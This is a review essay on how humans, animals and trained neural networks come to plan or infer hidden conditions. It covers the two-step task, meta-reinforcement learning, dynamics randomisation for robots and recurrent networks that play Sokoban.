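Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011. In a later version, the player chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to a red planet on 70% of trips and to a purple planet on the other 30%, while ship B does the reverse. Psychologists call a trip to a ship's more frequent destination a common transition and a trip to the other planet a rare one. On each planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who gives either a piece of treasure or nothing. Each alien's probability of giving treasure drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

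The ships' probabilities never change, so the dynamics stay fixed while the goal varies. The change in goal is hidden, because the player can learn which aliens are generous only by visiting them.

Rare transitions reveal how the player chooses. Suppose the player takes ship A, lands on the purple planet by chance and finds treasure. Someone who simply repeats rewarded actions will take A again. A planner will switch to B, because B is more likely to return to the purple planet. The two strategies lead to different choices only after rare transitions:

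| Last trip | Stored values favour | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, treasure | Same ship | Same ship |
| Common transition, nothing | Other ship | Other ship |
| Rare transition, treasure | Same ship | Other ship |
| Rare transition, nothing | Other ship | Same ship |

People's choices usually fall between the two patterns. To measure the mixture, researchers assume that people value each ship at

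Q = w · Q_planned + (1 − w) · Q_stored

and find the weight w that best fits each person's choices. A weight of 0 means pure reliance on stored values, and a weight of 1 means pure planning. The planned value of ship A is 0.7 times the value of the better alien on the red planet plus 0.3 times the value of the better alien on the purple planet.

### Volatility and noise

In *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans* (2011), Simon and Daw worked out when stored values fall furthest behind. They separated volatility (how fast average rewards change) from noise (how much single rewards scatter around the average).

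Suppose a door leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, and one room currently pays 2 coins and the other 3. A planner keeps an estimate for each room and averages them to value the door, while an agent with stored values keeps only one number for the door. That agent receives 2 coins on some visits and 3 on others, and it cannot distinguish this variation from a change in what the rooms pay. It therefore has to average over many visits, so it responds slowly when the payments do change.

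If σ is the standard deviation of the change in average reward from one trial to the next, and ε is the standard deviation of the noise, the planner's mean squared error settles at

U = ½ · ( σ · √(σ² + 4ε²) + σ² )

when it learns at the best possible rate. For stored values, the difference d between the two rooms acts as extra noise, so 4ε² becomes 4ε² + d².

With d = 1, σ = 0.1 and no noise, the error is 0.01 for the planner and 0.055 for stored values, more than five times as large. If the noise ε rises to 0.5, the error is 0.055 for the planner and 0.076 for stored values. The planner loses most of its advantage because it now also has to average over many visits.

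Low volatility also makes planning less useful. With σ = 0.01 and no noise, even the stored value is off by only about 0.005, which would rarely lead to a wrong choice between doors whose rewards differ clearly. When volatility is very high, rewards change so fast that the planner's estimates are out of date before it can use them.

Simon and Daw checked this analysis on randomly generated problems with eight states and two actions. Each agent learned from the same 1,000 choices, and the researchers repeated the simulation 5,000 times for each combination of volatility and noise. The planner's lead was largest when volatility was high and noise was low.

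They then tested people on a rotating disc with four pairs of coloured squares. Choosing a square earned up to five coins and turned the disc, usually to a neighbouring pair. Each person made 500 choices under one of 12 combinations of volatility and noise. The researchers measured planning by how much people relied on the last reward at the place where a choice would probably lead. They measured the use of stored values by how much people relied on the reward that had followed the same choice last time. The two rewards could differ because the disc sometimes turned to an unexpected pair, or because the person had since reached the likely destination by another route.

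Among the 50 people in the analysis, those who faced more volatile rewards relied less on stored values, but they did not plan measurably more. Those who faced more noise planned less, with no clear change in their use of stored values. The balance between planning and stored values therefore shifted as the theory predicted in both cases. However, the measure is based only on the latest rewards, so a change in how quickly people learned could look like a change of strategy.

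### Why the original task hardly rewards planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated the original two-step task with a planner and an agent that used stored values, each tuned to find the most treasure. The planner found treasure on 55.7% of trials and the other agent on 55.8%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that picked its ship at random and used stored values only to choose an alien.

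*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) found no benefit from planning across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness in choice, and identified five features of the task that explain why.

Three of the features make the choice of ship unimportant. The aliens' probabilities stay between 0.25 and 0.75, so any two differ by only about 0.17 on average. Having two aliens on each planet narrows the gap between the planets, because each planet is more likely to have at least one good alien. Rare transitions then shrink the gap between the ships. If the better alien gives treasure 40% of the time on the red planet and 60% of the time on the purple one, ship A yields an average of 0.46 pieces of treasure per trip and ship B 0.54, so choosing the better ship gains only 0.08.

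*On the Reliability and Generalizability of Brain-inspired Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a task in which uncertain transitions are meant to favour stored values, and constantly changing goals are meant to favour planning.

The other two features affect learning. The probabilities of treasure drift by only about 0.025 per trial, slowly enough for stored values to track them. Because an alien gives either one piece of treasure or none, a single visit reveals little about how likely it is to give treasure.

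Kool and colleagues varied how quickly reward probabilities drifted in simulations. With the original range of probabilities, planning helped most at a drift of 0.1 per trial, four times the original rate. When probabilities could range from 0 to 1, it helped most at 0.2. Beyond those rates, the benefit fell because the probabilities changed too quickly to learn. Even at the best rates, planning added little reward until the researchers changed other features too.

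In simulations of all 32 combinations of the five changes, each change had little effect by itself, but all five together made the relation between planning and reward about 230 times as strong. No version with only four changes came close to that increase.

In the redesigned task, each trial starts with one of two pairs of ships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other always flies to the purple planet. A single alien on each planet gives between −4 and 5 points, and the amounts change quickly.

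Suppose a player takes a ship from the first pair to the red planet and finds that the alien there now gives −3 points instead of 4. The next trial offers the second pair of ships. A planner avoids the ship that goes to the red planet. An agent that relies on stored values may still take it, because it has updated only the value of the ship it flew last time.

Kool and colleagues gave one version or the other to 406 people and analysed the choices of 381:

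| | Original task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Median planning weight w | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between w and reward | 0.10, not significant | 0.55 |
| Predicted reward per trial with no planning | 0.52 pieces of treasure | 0.58 points |
| Predicted reward per trial with pure planning | 0.52 pieces of treasure | 1.25 points |

Attentive people might both plan more and earn more, so a correlation across people does not prove that planning raised their earnings. The causal explanation is more plausible given the simulations, in which the researchers could change w and leave everything else the same.

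The higher planning weight in the redesigned task suggests that people plan more when planning earns more reward. But Kool and colleagues note that the reliable ships or the risk of losing points could have prompted more planning without people weighing effort against reward. They also suggest that people plan in the original task because planning is usually rewarded in ordinary life, and they may expect the same in the laboratory. Stress, a distracting second task and long practice all reduce planning in the original task, while researchers have found little that increases it. We would expect this if planning takes effort and brings no extra reward there.

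### Training people to plan

In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn to plan more after experience that rewards planning. They gave 140 students a version of the redesigned task with two phases of 125 trials. In the first phase, the pair of ships changed on 80% of trials for one group and 20% for the other. Both groups saw each pair equally often, and the aliens' rewards drifted in the same way for both. Nobody told the students how often the pairs would change.

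When the same pair returns, an agent with stored values can use what it learned on the last trial. This was possible on four trials in five for the repetition group and one in five for the alternation group. In simulations of 500 agents per group, the correlation between planning weight and reward was 0.17 with frequent alternation and 0.04 with frequent repetition. Planning therefore improved reward more in the alternation group, although the advantage was small.

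In the second phase, the pair changed on half of the trials for everyone. The mean planning weight was 0.79 in the alternation group and 0.67 in the repetition group, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups now faced the same task, so the difference most likely came from their earlier experience. Of the human experiments on this task, this one comes closest to testing whether people learn to plan from their training conditions.

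The training varied the starting state, while the rewards changed equally fast for both groups. So how much the students planned seems to have depended on how often they had to choose from a starting point where their stored values were out of date, rather than only on how often rewards changed. In ordinary navigation, moving the goal and starting from many places might together have a similar effect.

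The evidence is still modest. Held and colleagues used a one-sided test, and the difference they expected in the raw choices did not appear, so the result depends on the fitted weights. The students may also have learned to treat the two ships that went to the same planet as equivalent, which would have let them apply what they learned from one ship to the other without looking ahead. Held and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not rule this out. Before the first phase, all the students had already learned where each ship went. The experience changed how they used that knowledge, but it did not have to create a model or the ability to plan.

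### Habits that look like planning

The pattern of repeated choices in the original task has a similar weakness, because habits can also produce it. Akam and colleagues showed this in a simplified version where each ship reached its usual planet on 80% of trips. One planet gave treasure 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. Planning now helped, with the planner finding treasure on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for an agent with ordinary stored values.

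But an agent could also do well with a fixed rule based on the last trial. If it finds treasure on the red planet, it takes ship A next, and if it finds nothing there, it takes ship B. It does the reverse after visiting the purple planet. These choices match the planner's column in the table of the four kinds of trip. Researchers can still detect this rule by looking at the trials before the last one, which affect a planner's estimates but not the rule's choices.

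Another habit is harder to detect. The agent tracks the probability that the red planet is currently rich. If this probability starts at 0.5, one piece of treasure on the red planet raises it to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. (The agent also allows for a small chance that the planets have swapped between trials.) It then takes ship A if the red planet is probably rich, and ship B if the purple one is.

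This agent earned about as much as the planner, and earlier trials influenced its choices in the same gradual way. But it relies on habit rather than planning, because it only has to learn which ship suits each of two hidden conditions and does not work out where either ship will go.

Changes that increase the reward from planning can make the test for planning less reliable. When transitions and rewards are less random, planning brings more reward, but the place where the agent last found treasure also becomes a better guide to the best ship. Ordinary stored values can produce part of the planning pattern in the simplified task. An agent tends to have a stronger preference when it has been choosing the right ship, and the right ship more often leads to a common transition with treasure. The agent then repeats its choice because of what it learned on earlier trials, but the analysis appears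 to show an effect of the latest transition. Akam and colleagues confirmed that researchers can correct for this by accounting for whether the last choice was right.

They thought such habits were unlikely to explain most results in people, who usually make only about 200 choices after learning how the task works. Animals often train for much longer, so they have more chance to learn the regularity. The opposite mistake is also possible. Held and colleagues mention the criticism that people who seem to rely on stored values may actually be planning with an inaccurate model.

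Akam and colleagues suggested making the habits harder to learn by occasionally swapping the ships' usual destinations. Knowing that the red planet is rich would then not be enough to choose a ship. A planner could handle a swap by updating its model of the ships, but a habit would need a separate answer for each combination of rich planet and destinations, four in all. Four answers are easy to store, but the number would grow quickly with more planets and possible routes.

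### Recurrent networks on the same task

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent neural network on a modified two-step task, using a model-free method over many episodes. The network's internal activity carried information from one step to the next, and it received its last action and reward as inputs. Its weights were fixed during the test, so it could adapt to a new episode only through its activity.

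The transition probabilities stayed the same throughout training. For each episode, the researchers randomly chose one second-stage state to give a reward 90% of the time and the other to give one 10% of the time. In the test, the network's choices had what they call a "perfectly model-based profile". Without information about the last reward, the network performed no better than chance.

This task is well suited to the hidden-state habit, because it has fixed transitions and only two arrangements of rewards. The apparent planner that model-free training produced may therefore have been using this habit, as Wang and colleagues themselves suspected. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) found evidence in other small tasks that the activity of such networks represents a belief about which task they face.

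In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) reported the same behaviour in eight separately trained networks. The networks' choices depended on earlier trials as well as the latest one. This rules out a habit based only on the last trial, but not the hidden-state habit, because Akam and colleagues had shown that earlier trials influence it too.

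Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, compared these explanations by analysing the choices and internal activity of trained recurrent networks. Planning and the hidden-state habit both fitted the choices better than ordinary stored values did, but only the hidden-state habit correctly predicted how the probability of each choice changed from trial to trial. With more training on this task, the networks moved closer to that habit.

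Planning and inference have been similarly hard to tell apart in experiments on mice. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) describes 18 mice trained on a two-step task with an upper and a lower reward port. When one port was more likely to give a reward, the other was usually less likely to. Even with more than 180,000 trials, the mice's choices could not show whether they were planning or inferring which port was better.

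The researchers therefore measured the activity of dopamine neurons, which responds to expected reward. After a mouse received a reward at one port, its dopamine response was weaker if the next trial led to the other port. This suggests the mouse had inferred that the other port was now worse. A standard planner that learns the value of each port separately would not show this effect. But the result does not entirely rule out planning, because a planner could also take into account that the two ports were linked.

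Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also built a network in which one part learned to predict the next observation and another learned to choose actions. The network produced the choice pattern usually taken as a sign of planning. However, it predicted an action's result only after selecting that action, and it used the predictions only for training, not to choose between actions.

Wang and colleagues suggested that more diverse tasks might lead to more explicit planning. They cited a 2007 study by Ilin, Kozma and Werbos, in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, a standard method of computing the best route. Each random maze has new walls that the network must deal with. In Wang and colleagues' two-step task, only the location of the better reward changed, so two stored answers were enough.

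## Varying hidden dynamics: memory, inference and fast adaptation

On the two-step task, a network could appear to plan by working out which of two hidden conditions held and using a stored answer for that condition. The same shortcut works when the hidden change affects the dynamics.

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor of seven squares, three moves from its charger at the right-hand end. The robot has two commands, "left" and "right". In half of its attempts the wires are swapped, so each command moves it the opposite way. The robot can see which square it is on, but not how it is wired.

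Without memory, the robot cannot reliably do well. If it always gives the command "right", it arrives in three moves in half of the attempts and never arrives in the rest. Its best memoryless policy is to toss a coin on every square, which takes 30 moves on average. It can't use its position as a reminder either. If it gives "left" whenever it is to the left of its starting square, then with swapped wires its first command, "right", moves it one square left, and its second, "left", moves it back to the start, where it repeats the mistake.

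The robot can solve the problem with one bit of memory, without having to work out where a later move would lead. It first gives the command "right". If it moves right, it keeps giving that command and arrives in three moves. If it moves left, it gives "left" from then on and arrives in five. The average is four moves, one more than if it could see the wires.

### Three ways to cope with a hidden condition

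An agent can use one cautious policy that works tolerably in every condition. Or it can infer the condition and then either use a stored response or plan with a model of that condition.

Caution may be enough if the conditions call for similar actions. Suppose the robot has to cross a floor that is dry half the time and icy otherwise. With long steps, it crosses a dry floor in 10 seconds but falls on ice. With short steps, it crosses either floor in 20 seconds. A robot that cannot tell the floors apart should take short steps. If it can test the floor first, it averages 15 seconds plus the time for the test, so testing saves time on average only if the test takes less than five seconds. In the corridor, caution fails because the two conditions call for opposite commands.

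Stored responses can cover more conditions than the agent could list. For example, friction can take infinitely many values, but a robot could estimate it and follow a rule that shortens its steps as the floor gets more slippery.

Planning has a clearer advantage when many hidden facts combine. Suppose a maze has 40 doors, and a mouse can find out whether a door is locked only by trying it. To the mouse, each door is open, locked or untried, so there are 3⁴⁰ possible states of knowledge, or about 10¹⁹. As with visible walls, this is far too many for a table of answers, so the mouse has to compute a route or accept a slower one, for example by going round each locked door it meets.

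### What an agent must remember

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that agents need memory in cases like the corridor. They considered an agent that knows its goal but not which of several sets of dynamics it faces. Suppose that two of these sets require different actions in the same state, and that every good policy is likely to pass through that state. An agent that is nearly optimal under both sets must then tend to have different memories there, depending on which set it faces.

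The proof puts a number on the difference. Let ε be the most value the agent loses in any condition compared with the best policy for it. Let ρ be the minimum probability that a good policy reaches the critical state, and Δ the cost of a wrong action there. If the agent reaches the state at step t₁ in one condition and t₂ in the other, then

D ≥ 1 − ε / (ρ · γ^t₁ · Δ) − ε / (ρ · γ^t₂ · Δ)

where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions of memories. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose every good policy reaches the state at step 5, γ is 0.99, a wrong action costs 0.5 and the agent loses at most 0.05. D is then at least 0.79. If the two conditions are equally likely, an observer who sees only the agent's memory could identify the right one at least 89% of the time.

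This theorem compares the agent with one that knows the condition from the start. The corridor robot cannot meet that standard on its first move, because it has seen no evidence about its wiring. The theorem therefore applies only where an agent can gather evidence before making the critical choice.

Different memories need not be a model of the dynamics. The corridor robot only has to remember which command to give. To recover the dynamics, Yamin and colleagues add probe goals, which reward the agent according to where its next step lands. For example, if a probe gives a reward of 1 for landing on a particular square, the value of an action under that probe is the probability that the action leads there.

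If the agent's memory is enough to predict the values of a rich set of probes, an observer can decode the local transition probabilities from that memory. The decoding error is at most twice the error in the predicted values, plus twice any mismatch between the probes and the outcomes of interest. The factor of two arises because two situations may leave the agent with the same memory even though their true values lie on opposite sides of the prediction. Like the theorem on varied goals, this theorem does not show that the agent plans.

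### A fork with swapped controls

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent sees its position and which arm to go to, but in half the episodes the commands for up and down are swapped. It can't tell whether they are swapped until it tries one at the fork. Reaching the end of the correct arm earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01.

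The researchers trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes each. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the controls from the agent's internal activity, and a separate network to predict the next square from that activity and the agent's action. The table compares the prediction network's errors at the fork with those of a guess that ignores the agent's activity.

| Agent | Success | Controls identified after a first try | Error in predicting next square | Error when ignoring activity |
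|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Sees its last few positions and actions | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, but sees which controls apply | 100% | – | 0% | 50% |
| Recurrent, and sees which controls apply | 78% | – | 0% | 52% |

The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always giving the same vertical command for each goal. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals, which left it hesitating at the fork or going back down the corridor. The recurrent agent that could see which controls applied still succeeded only 78% of the time, so the other recurrent agents may have failed more because they were hard to train than because they had to infer the controls.

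On the first visit to the fork, no agent's activity could reveal whether the controls were swapped, because the agents had no evidence yet. After a first try, the agents with memory stored this information almost perfectly. This is good evidence that they inferred the controls, but weaker evidence that they had a world model, because an agent's memory might contain only the one bit for "swapped", and the network that predicts the next square could learn for itself what swapped controls do.

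### Coping with every change in the environment

One bit is enough to distinguish two conditions, but Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with a very large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model predicts which events tend to occur together and also what would happen if someone intervened to change part of the environment.

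Suppose a cage contains a lamp and a metal plate, and a mouse earns food by guessing whether the plate is warm. The plate is warm 60% of the time. An observer wants to know whether the lamp heats the plate. The observer can tell the mouse that someone will switch on the lamp with probability q and will otherwise cool the plate. If switching on the lamp warms the plate 80% of the time, the plate will be warm with probability 0.8q, so an optimal mouse guesses "warm" once q exceeds 0.625. If the lamp has no effect, the probability is 0.6q, and the mouse switches at about 0.83. The observer can therefore infer the lamp's effect from the value of q at which the mouse changes its guess.

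The proof repeats this for mixtures of changes to every variable that affects the reward, and shows that in almost all such tasks, optimal choices determine the whole causal structure and its probabilities. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the loss, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. In the example, a mouse that may lose up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, so the observer would estimate the lamp's effect at between 0.76 and 0.84.

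Here the mouse knows what has changed. Richens and Everitt point out that the result also covers agents that manage without this information, since such an agent could ignore the information if it were provided. They also proved the converse, that a sufficiently accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

Richens and Everitt's proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it does not cover mazes. According to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequential problems where actions do affect the environment. Richens and Everitt also warn that rewarding an agent for coping with many environments may not be enough for it to learn a causal model, because its training data may not contain the necessary information.

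In their later work on varied goals, Richens and colleagues combined the two theorems to show that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. They considered a state with two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within the same time step. The transition function gives the probability of each combination of X and Y after each action, which is enough to plan for any goal. But almost any such set of probabilities fits both X causing Y and Y causing X.

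Suppose the cage now has a lever that tends to turn on the lamp and warm the plate together. A mouse that knows the probability of each combination of lamp and plate states after a pull can pursue any goal involving the two. If someone then removes the bulb, the lever will still warm the plate only if something other than the lamp was heating it. The mouse didn't need to know what heated the plate when only its goals varied.

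This comparison covers only agents that can cope with every goal or a very large set of changes, so it does not show that a robot trained on a few kinds of floor has learned more than one trained on many goals. The corridor robot, for example, copes with both of its environments despite having learned very little about either.

### Robots trained with random physics

Engineers vary hidden dynamics in training because a simulator never matches a real robot exactly. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They randomised 95 physical parameters, most of which stayed fixed within an episode. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the puck's friction ranged from 0.1 to 5. They also varied the table's height, the delay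 between actions and the sensor noise.

The networks did not receive these parameters as inputs. One had a recurrent memory, one saw its last eight states and actions, and two saw only the present state. The researchers then tested all four on a real arm without further training:

| Network | Success with random physics in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
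| Last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly helped, but memory was less important than in the corridor. A network without memory could find a policy that worked under most of the physics settings. The recurrent network's lead on the real arm could be due to chance, because there were so few real trials. The recurrent network did just as well (91%) after the researchers stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed its friction.

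Some of the benefit came from sensor noise, which changed at every step and so left no stable condition to identify. Training the recurrent network without this noise reduced its success rate on the real arm to 25%. Training with the noise rewarded tolerating errors more than inferring the physics. The target also changed between episodes, so the experiment varied both goals and dynamics.

Later results on walking robots were mixed. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) found that recurrent networks trained with randomised physics stayed upright best across ten sets of simulated dynamics. Without randomisation, recurrent networks earned more reward in training than memoryless ones but transferred no better to new dynamics, perhaps because they had fitted one simulator too closely. In *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023),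 a memoryless network trained with randomisation did best on the real robot, beating a network that saw a short history. The researchers did not try their recurrent network on the robot because they thought it might run too slowly.

### Evidence that a network identifies its physics

Better evidence of inference comes from a robot hand that OpenAI trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a method that widens the range of simulated physics as the network improves. The network had a recurrent memory. It received each turn or flip as a goal, so it did not have to solve the puzzle itself.

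The researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than the later average of four seconds. Part of this delay came from the cube's awkward starting position, so they also erased the network's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips. Each time, the next flip was slower, and later flips sped up again.

In another test, the researchers suddenly changed the physics but left the network's memory intact. The hand again slowed down and then recovered, but it was more likely to fail than after the network lost its memory. This suggests the network was still acting on what it had inferred about the old physics. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then fell as the network adjusted, although it never did as well as with every joint working.

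They also tried to read physical properties from the network's memory, though the network had not been trained to report them. After a few seconds, a small classifier predicted whether the cube was larger than average with over 80% accuracy, but it did little better than chance for the cube's mass. The size information was also rough. When the classifier had to choose among eight size ranges, it remained about as uncertain as if four of them were equally likely. The researchers concluded that the network stores only as much information as it needs to act well.

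Networks trained on wider ranges of physics gave more information about size. In a simpler task with a solid block, the classifier's accuracy rose from 68% for the network trained on the narrowest range to 83% for the one trained on the widest. But the networks with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the wider ranges may not explain the whole improvement.

Randomised physics is still common in robotics. *SSR* (2026) trains a humanoid robot while varying its body weight from 2 kilograms below normal to 12.5 kilograms above, and its motor strength from 80 to 120% of normal. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) draws new physical parameters for each episode and delays the robot's actions by up to 20 milliseconds.

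Engineers now often build in the inference that OpenAI's hand had to learn for itself. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) trains a four-legged robot with friction between 0.05 and 4.5. The policy uses a short code that summarises the conditions, and a separate network learns to produce this code from the last 100 observations. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) slightly widened the range of physics so that the policy would make better use of such a code. If the conditions are similar enough, a policy can ignore the code and use one cautious response.

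*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) objects that networks of this kind learn correlations between recent experience and hidden physics, without learning to predict how the robot will move. This description seems fair, but a robot may not need such predictions. A robot that takes shorter steps when its feet slip has adapted without predicting where any step will lead. The paper's own method improves an existing policy inside a learned model of the new dynamics, which is background planning. The paper also mentions SimDist, which plans with a learned model while the robot is moving, which takes extra computation. In both cases the designers supplied the procedure that uses the model.

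### Belief states in trained networks

There is a general reason to expect training on hidden conditions to produce inference. An agent that cannot see its condition can summarise its experience in a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible condition. Bayes' rule specifies how new evidence should change these probabilities. The hidden-state habit on the two-step task relied on a simple belief of this kind.

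*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) explains why a network might learn to do this. In its example, a biologist has measured three insects of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres and wants to predict the next one's length. Species' average lengths vary around 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. The three insects average 14.3 centimetres, but the best estimate is 13.8, because most species have a lower average than that of these three insects.

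Suppose we train a recurrent network to predict the next insect across many species. Bayesian predictions score best on average, so training pushes the network towards them, although nobody gives it Bayes' rule. The same argument applies to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) argues that such an agent's memory comes to represent everything in its history that it needs to predict what happens next. This assumes that the network is large enough and that training finds the best solution.

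In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which an agent chooses between two sources of reward. Trained recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like optimal Bayesian agents. The researchers could also translate the networks' memory states into Bayesian belief states with little error.

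Translation in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks retain unnecessary details. For example, a Bayesian agent needs only the number of heads and tails to estimate a coin's bias. A network may store heads-tails-heads differently from tails-heads-heads because training doesn't reward it for storing them the same way.

The researchers could often decode belief states from the memory of untrained networks too. Even a random recurrent network tends to keep a jumbled record of its inputs, and another network can compute the belief from that record. Finding information about the controls or the physics in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that training put it there. The evidence from the robot hand is stronger, because changes to its memory and its physics affected its behaviour.

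*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* tested the role of memory by comparing two networks. One could carry its memory from one episode to the next. The other lost its memory after every episode but received the task's identity from the second episode onwards. They performed equally well in a game with two levers and in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, so the first network's memory was apparently as useful as knowing the task.

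The paper also uses this idea to explain why a simulated ant in an earlier experiment, trained to walk forwards, could not adapt to walking backwards. A network that learns to recognise the conditions in its training may have no useful belief about conditions outside it.

Training by reward alone can also fail to produce good inference. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a game with eleven levers. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave 1 or less, but the amount identified the best lever, so a reward of 0.3 meant that lever 3 was best. An ordinary recurrent network learned to try the eleventh lever first, but did not consistently use the information it got.

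Another network of the same size learned the best policy. Its recurrent part learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate part learned to choose actions from the resulting belief. This network also adapted better in a game where the agent has to listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. When the sounds were more reliable than in training, it averaged −15.9, compared with −25.6 for the ordinary network.

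Learning to predict therefore improved inference but did not make the network a planner. A memoryless network, trained by a model-free method, chose actions directly from the current belief. Even giving up immediate reward for information, which looks like planning ahead, can be a stored habit. In the game with eleven levers, the best policy is always to pull the eleventh first, then the one it indicates.

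### Learning unfamiliar rules during play

In all these experiments, the network trained on conditions similar to those in the test. ARC-AGI-3, a test of small interactive games, is more demanding because a player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and goal of each game. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while leading AI models scored under 1%.

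By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

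These models can work out unfamiliar dynamics while they play, but their scores are not enough to identify which kind of variation in training produced the skill. The models have to discover the games' goals as well as their rules, and they differ from their predecessors in many ways besides the variety of their training tasks.

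## Varying visible layouts: planning found inside trained networks

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover each game's rules by trying things out. In many other tasks, the rules never change and the agent can see everything that does change, such as the positions of walls, objects and targets. It needs only a method for turning any map into a route, because it has no hidden condition to infer and no map to remember.

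One such method labels each square with its distance from the food. A neural network could do this with few weights, because every square follows the same rule of taking the lowest label among its connected neighbours and adding one. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it has to learn the rule only once. If it is also recurrent, it can repeat the rule as often as necessary. A route of 20 moves takes about 20 rounds, so a network that worked this way would find longer routes when it had more time to compute.

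Training may not produce a planning method if a simpler one earns nearly as much reward. A mouse can get through many mazes, though slowly, by keeping one paw on the wall. The puzzle game Sokoban is a harder test because one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

### A network that learned Sokoban

In the version that Guez and colleagues used, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an area of eight by eight squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box in a corridor can cut off part of the level. Solving a level earns 10 points, and each box placed on a target earns 1. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target therefore brings a quick reward even when it blocks the other boxes. The walls, boxes, targets and starting position differ between levels, but the rules stay the same.

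The network has three recurrent layers, each with a grid of activity that lines up with the board. Each layer updates a square mainly from that square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move, and its activity carries over to the next move. Each run through the layers is a "tick". Nothing in the design represents a future move or a search. The researchers trained the network by a model-free method on 900,000 levels and compared it with others on new levels:

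| Network | New levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with a grid in each layer | 80% | 99% |
| Deep feedforward (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional | 25% | 92% |
| Built to simulate moves ahead (I2A) | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent, without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| Built to imitate a planning algorithm (VIN) | 12% | 56% |

The general-purpose network beat two designs with built-in planning. But success on new levels is weak evidence of planning, since the ResNet solved 96% of them without being able to carry an unfinished plan from one move to the next.

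### More layouts and more time

Guez and colleagues also trained networks on only 10,000 or 1,000 levels, to see whether they would memorise solutions. After training on 10,000 levels, the full network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one tick per move. Both networks had seen the same layouts, so what they learned from the variation also depended on their design.

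Networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of the levels they were trained on. The researchers suggest that a large set has enough easy levels to lead a network gradually to harder ones, while a network with few levels may never find a solution to the hard ones. Varied layouts may therefore help a network to learn at all, as well as discouraging memorisation. The experiment does not show how many layouts are needed to produce a planner, because the researchers did not look for plans inside the networks.

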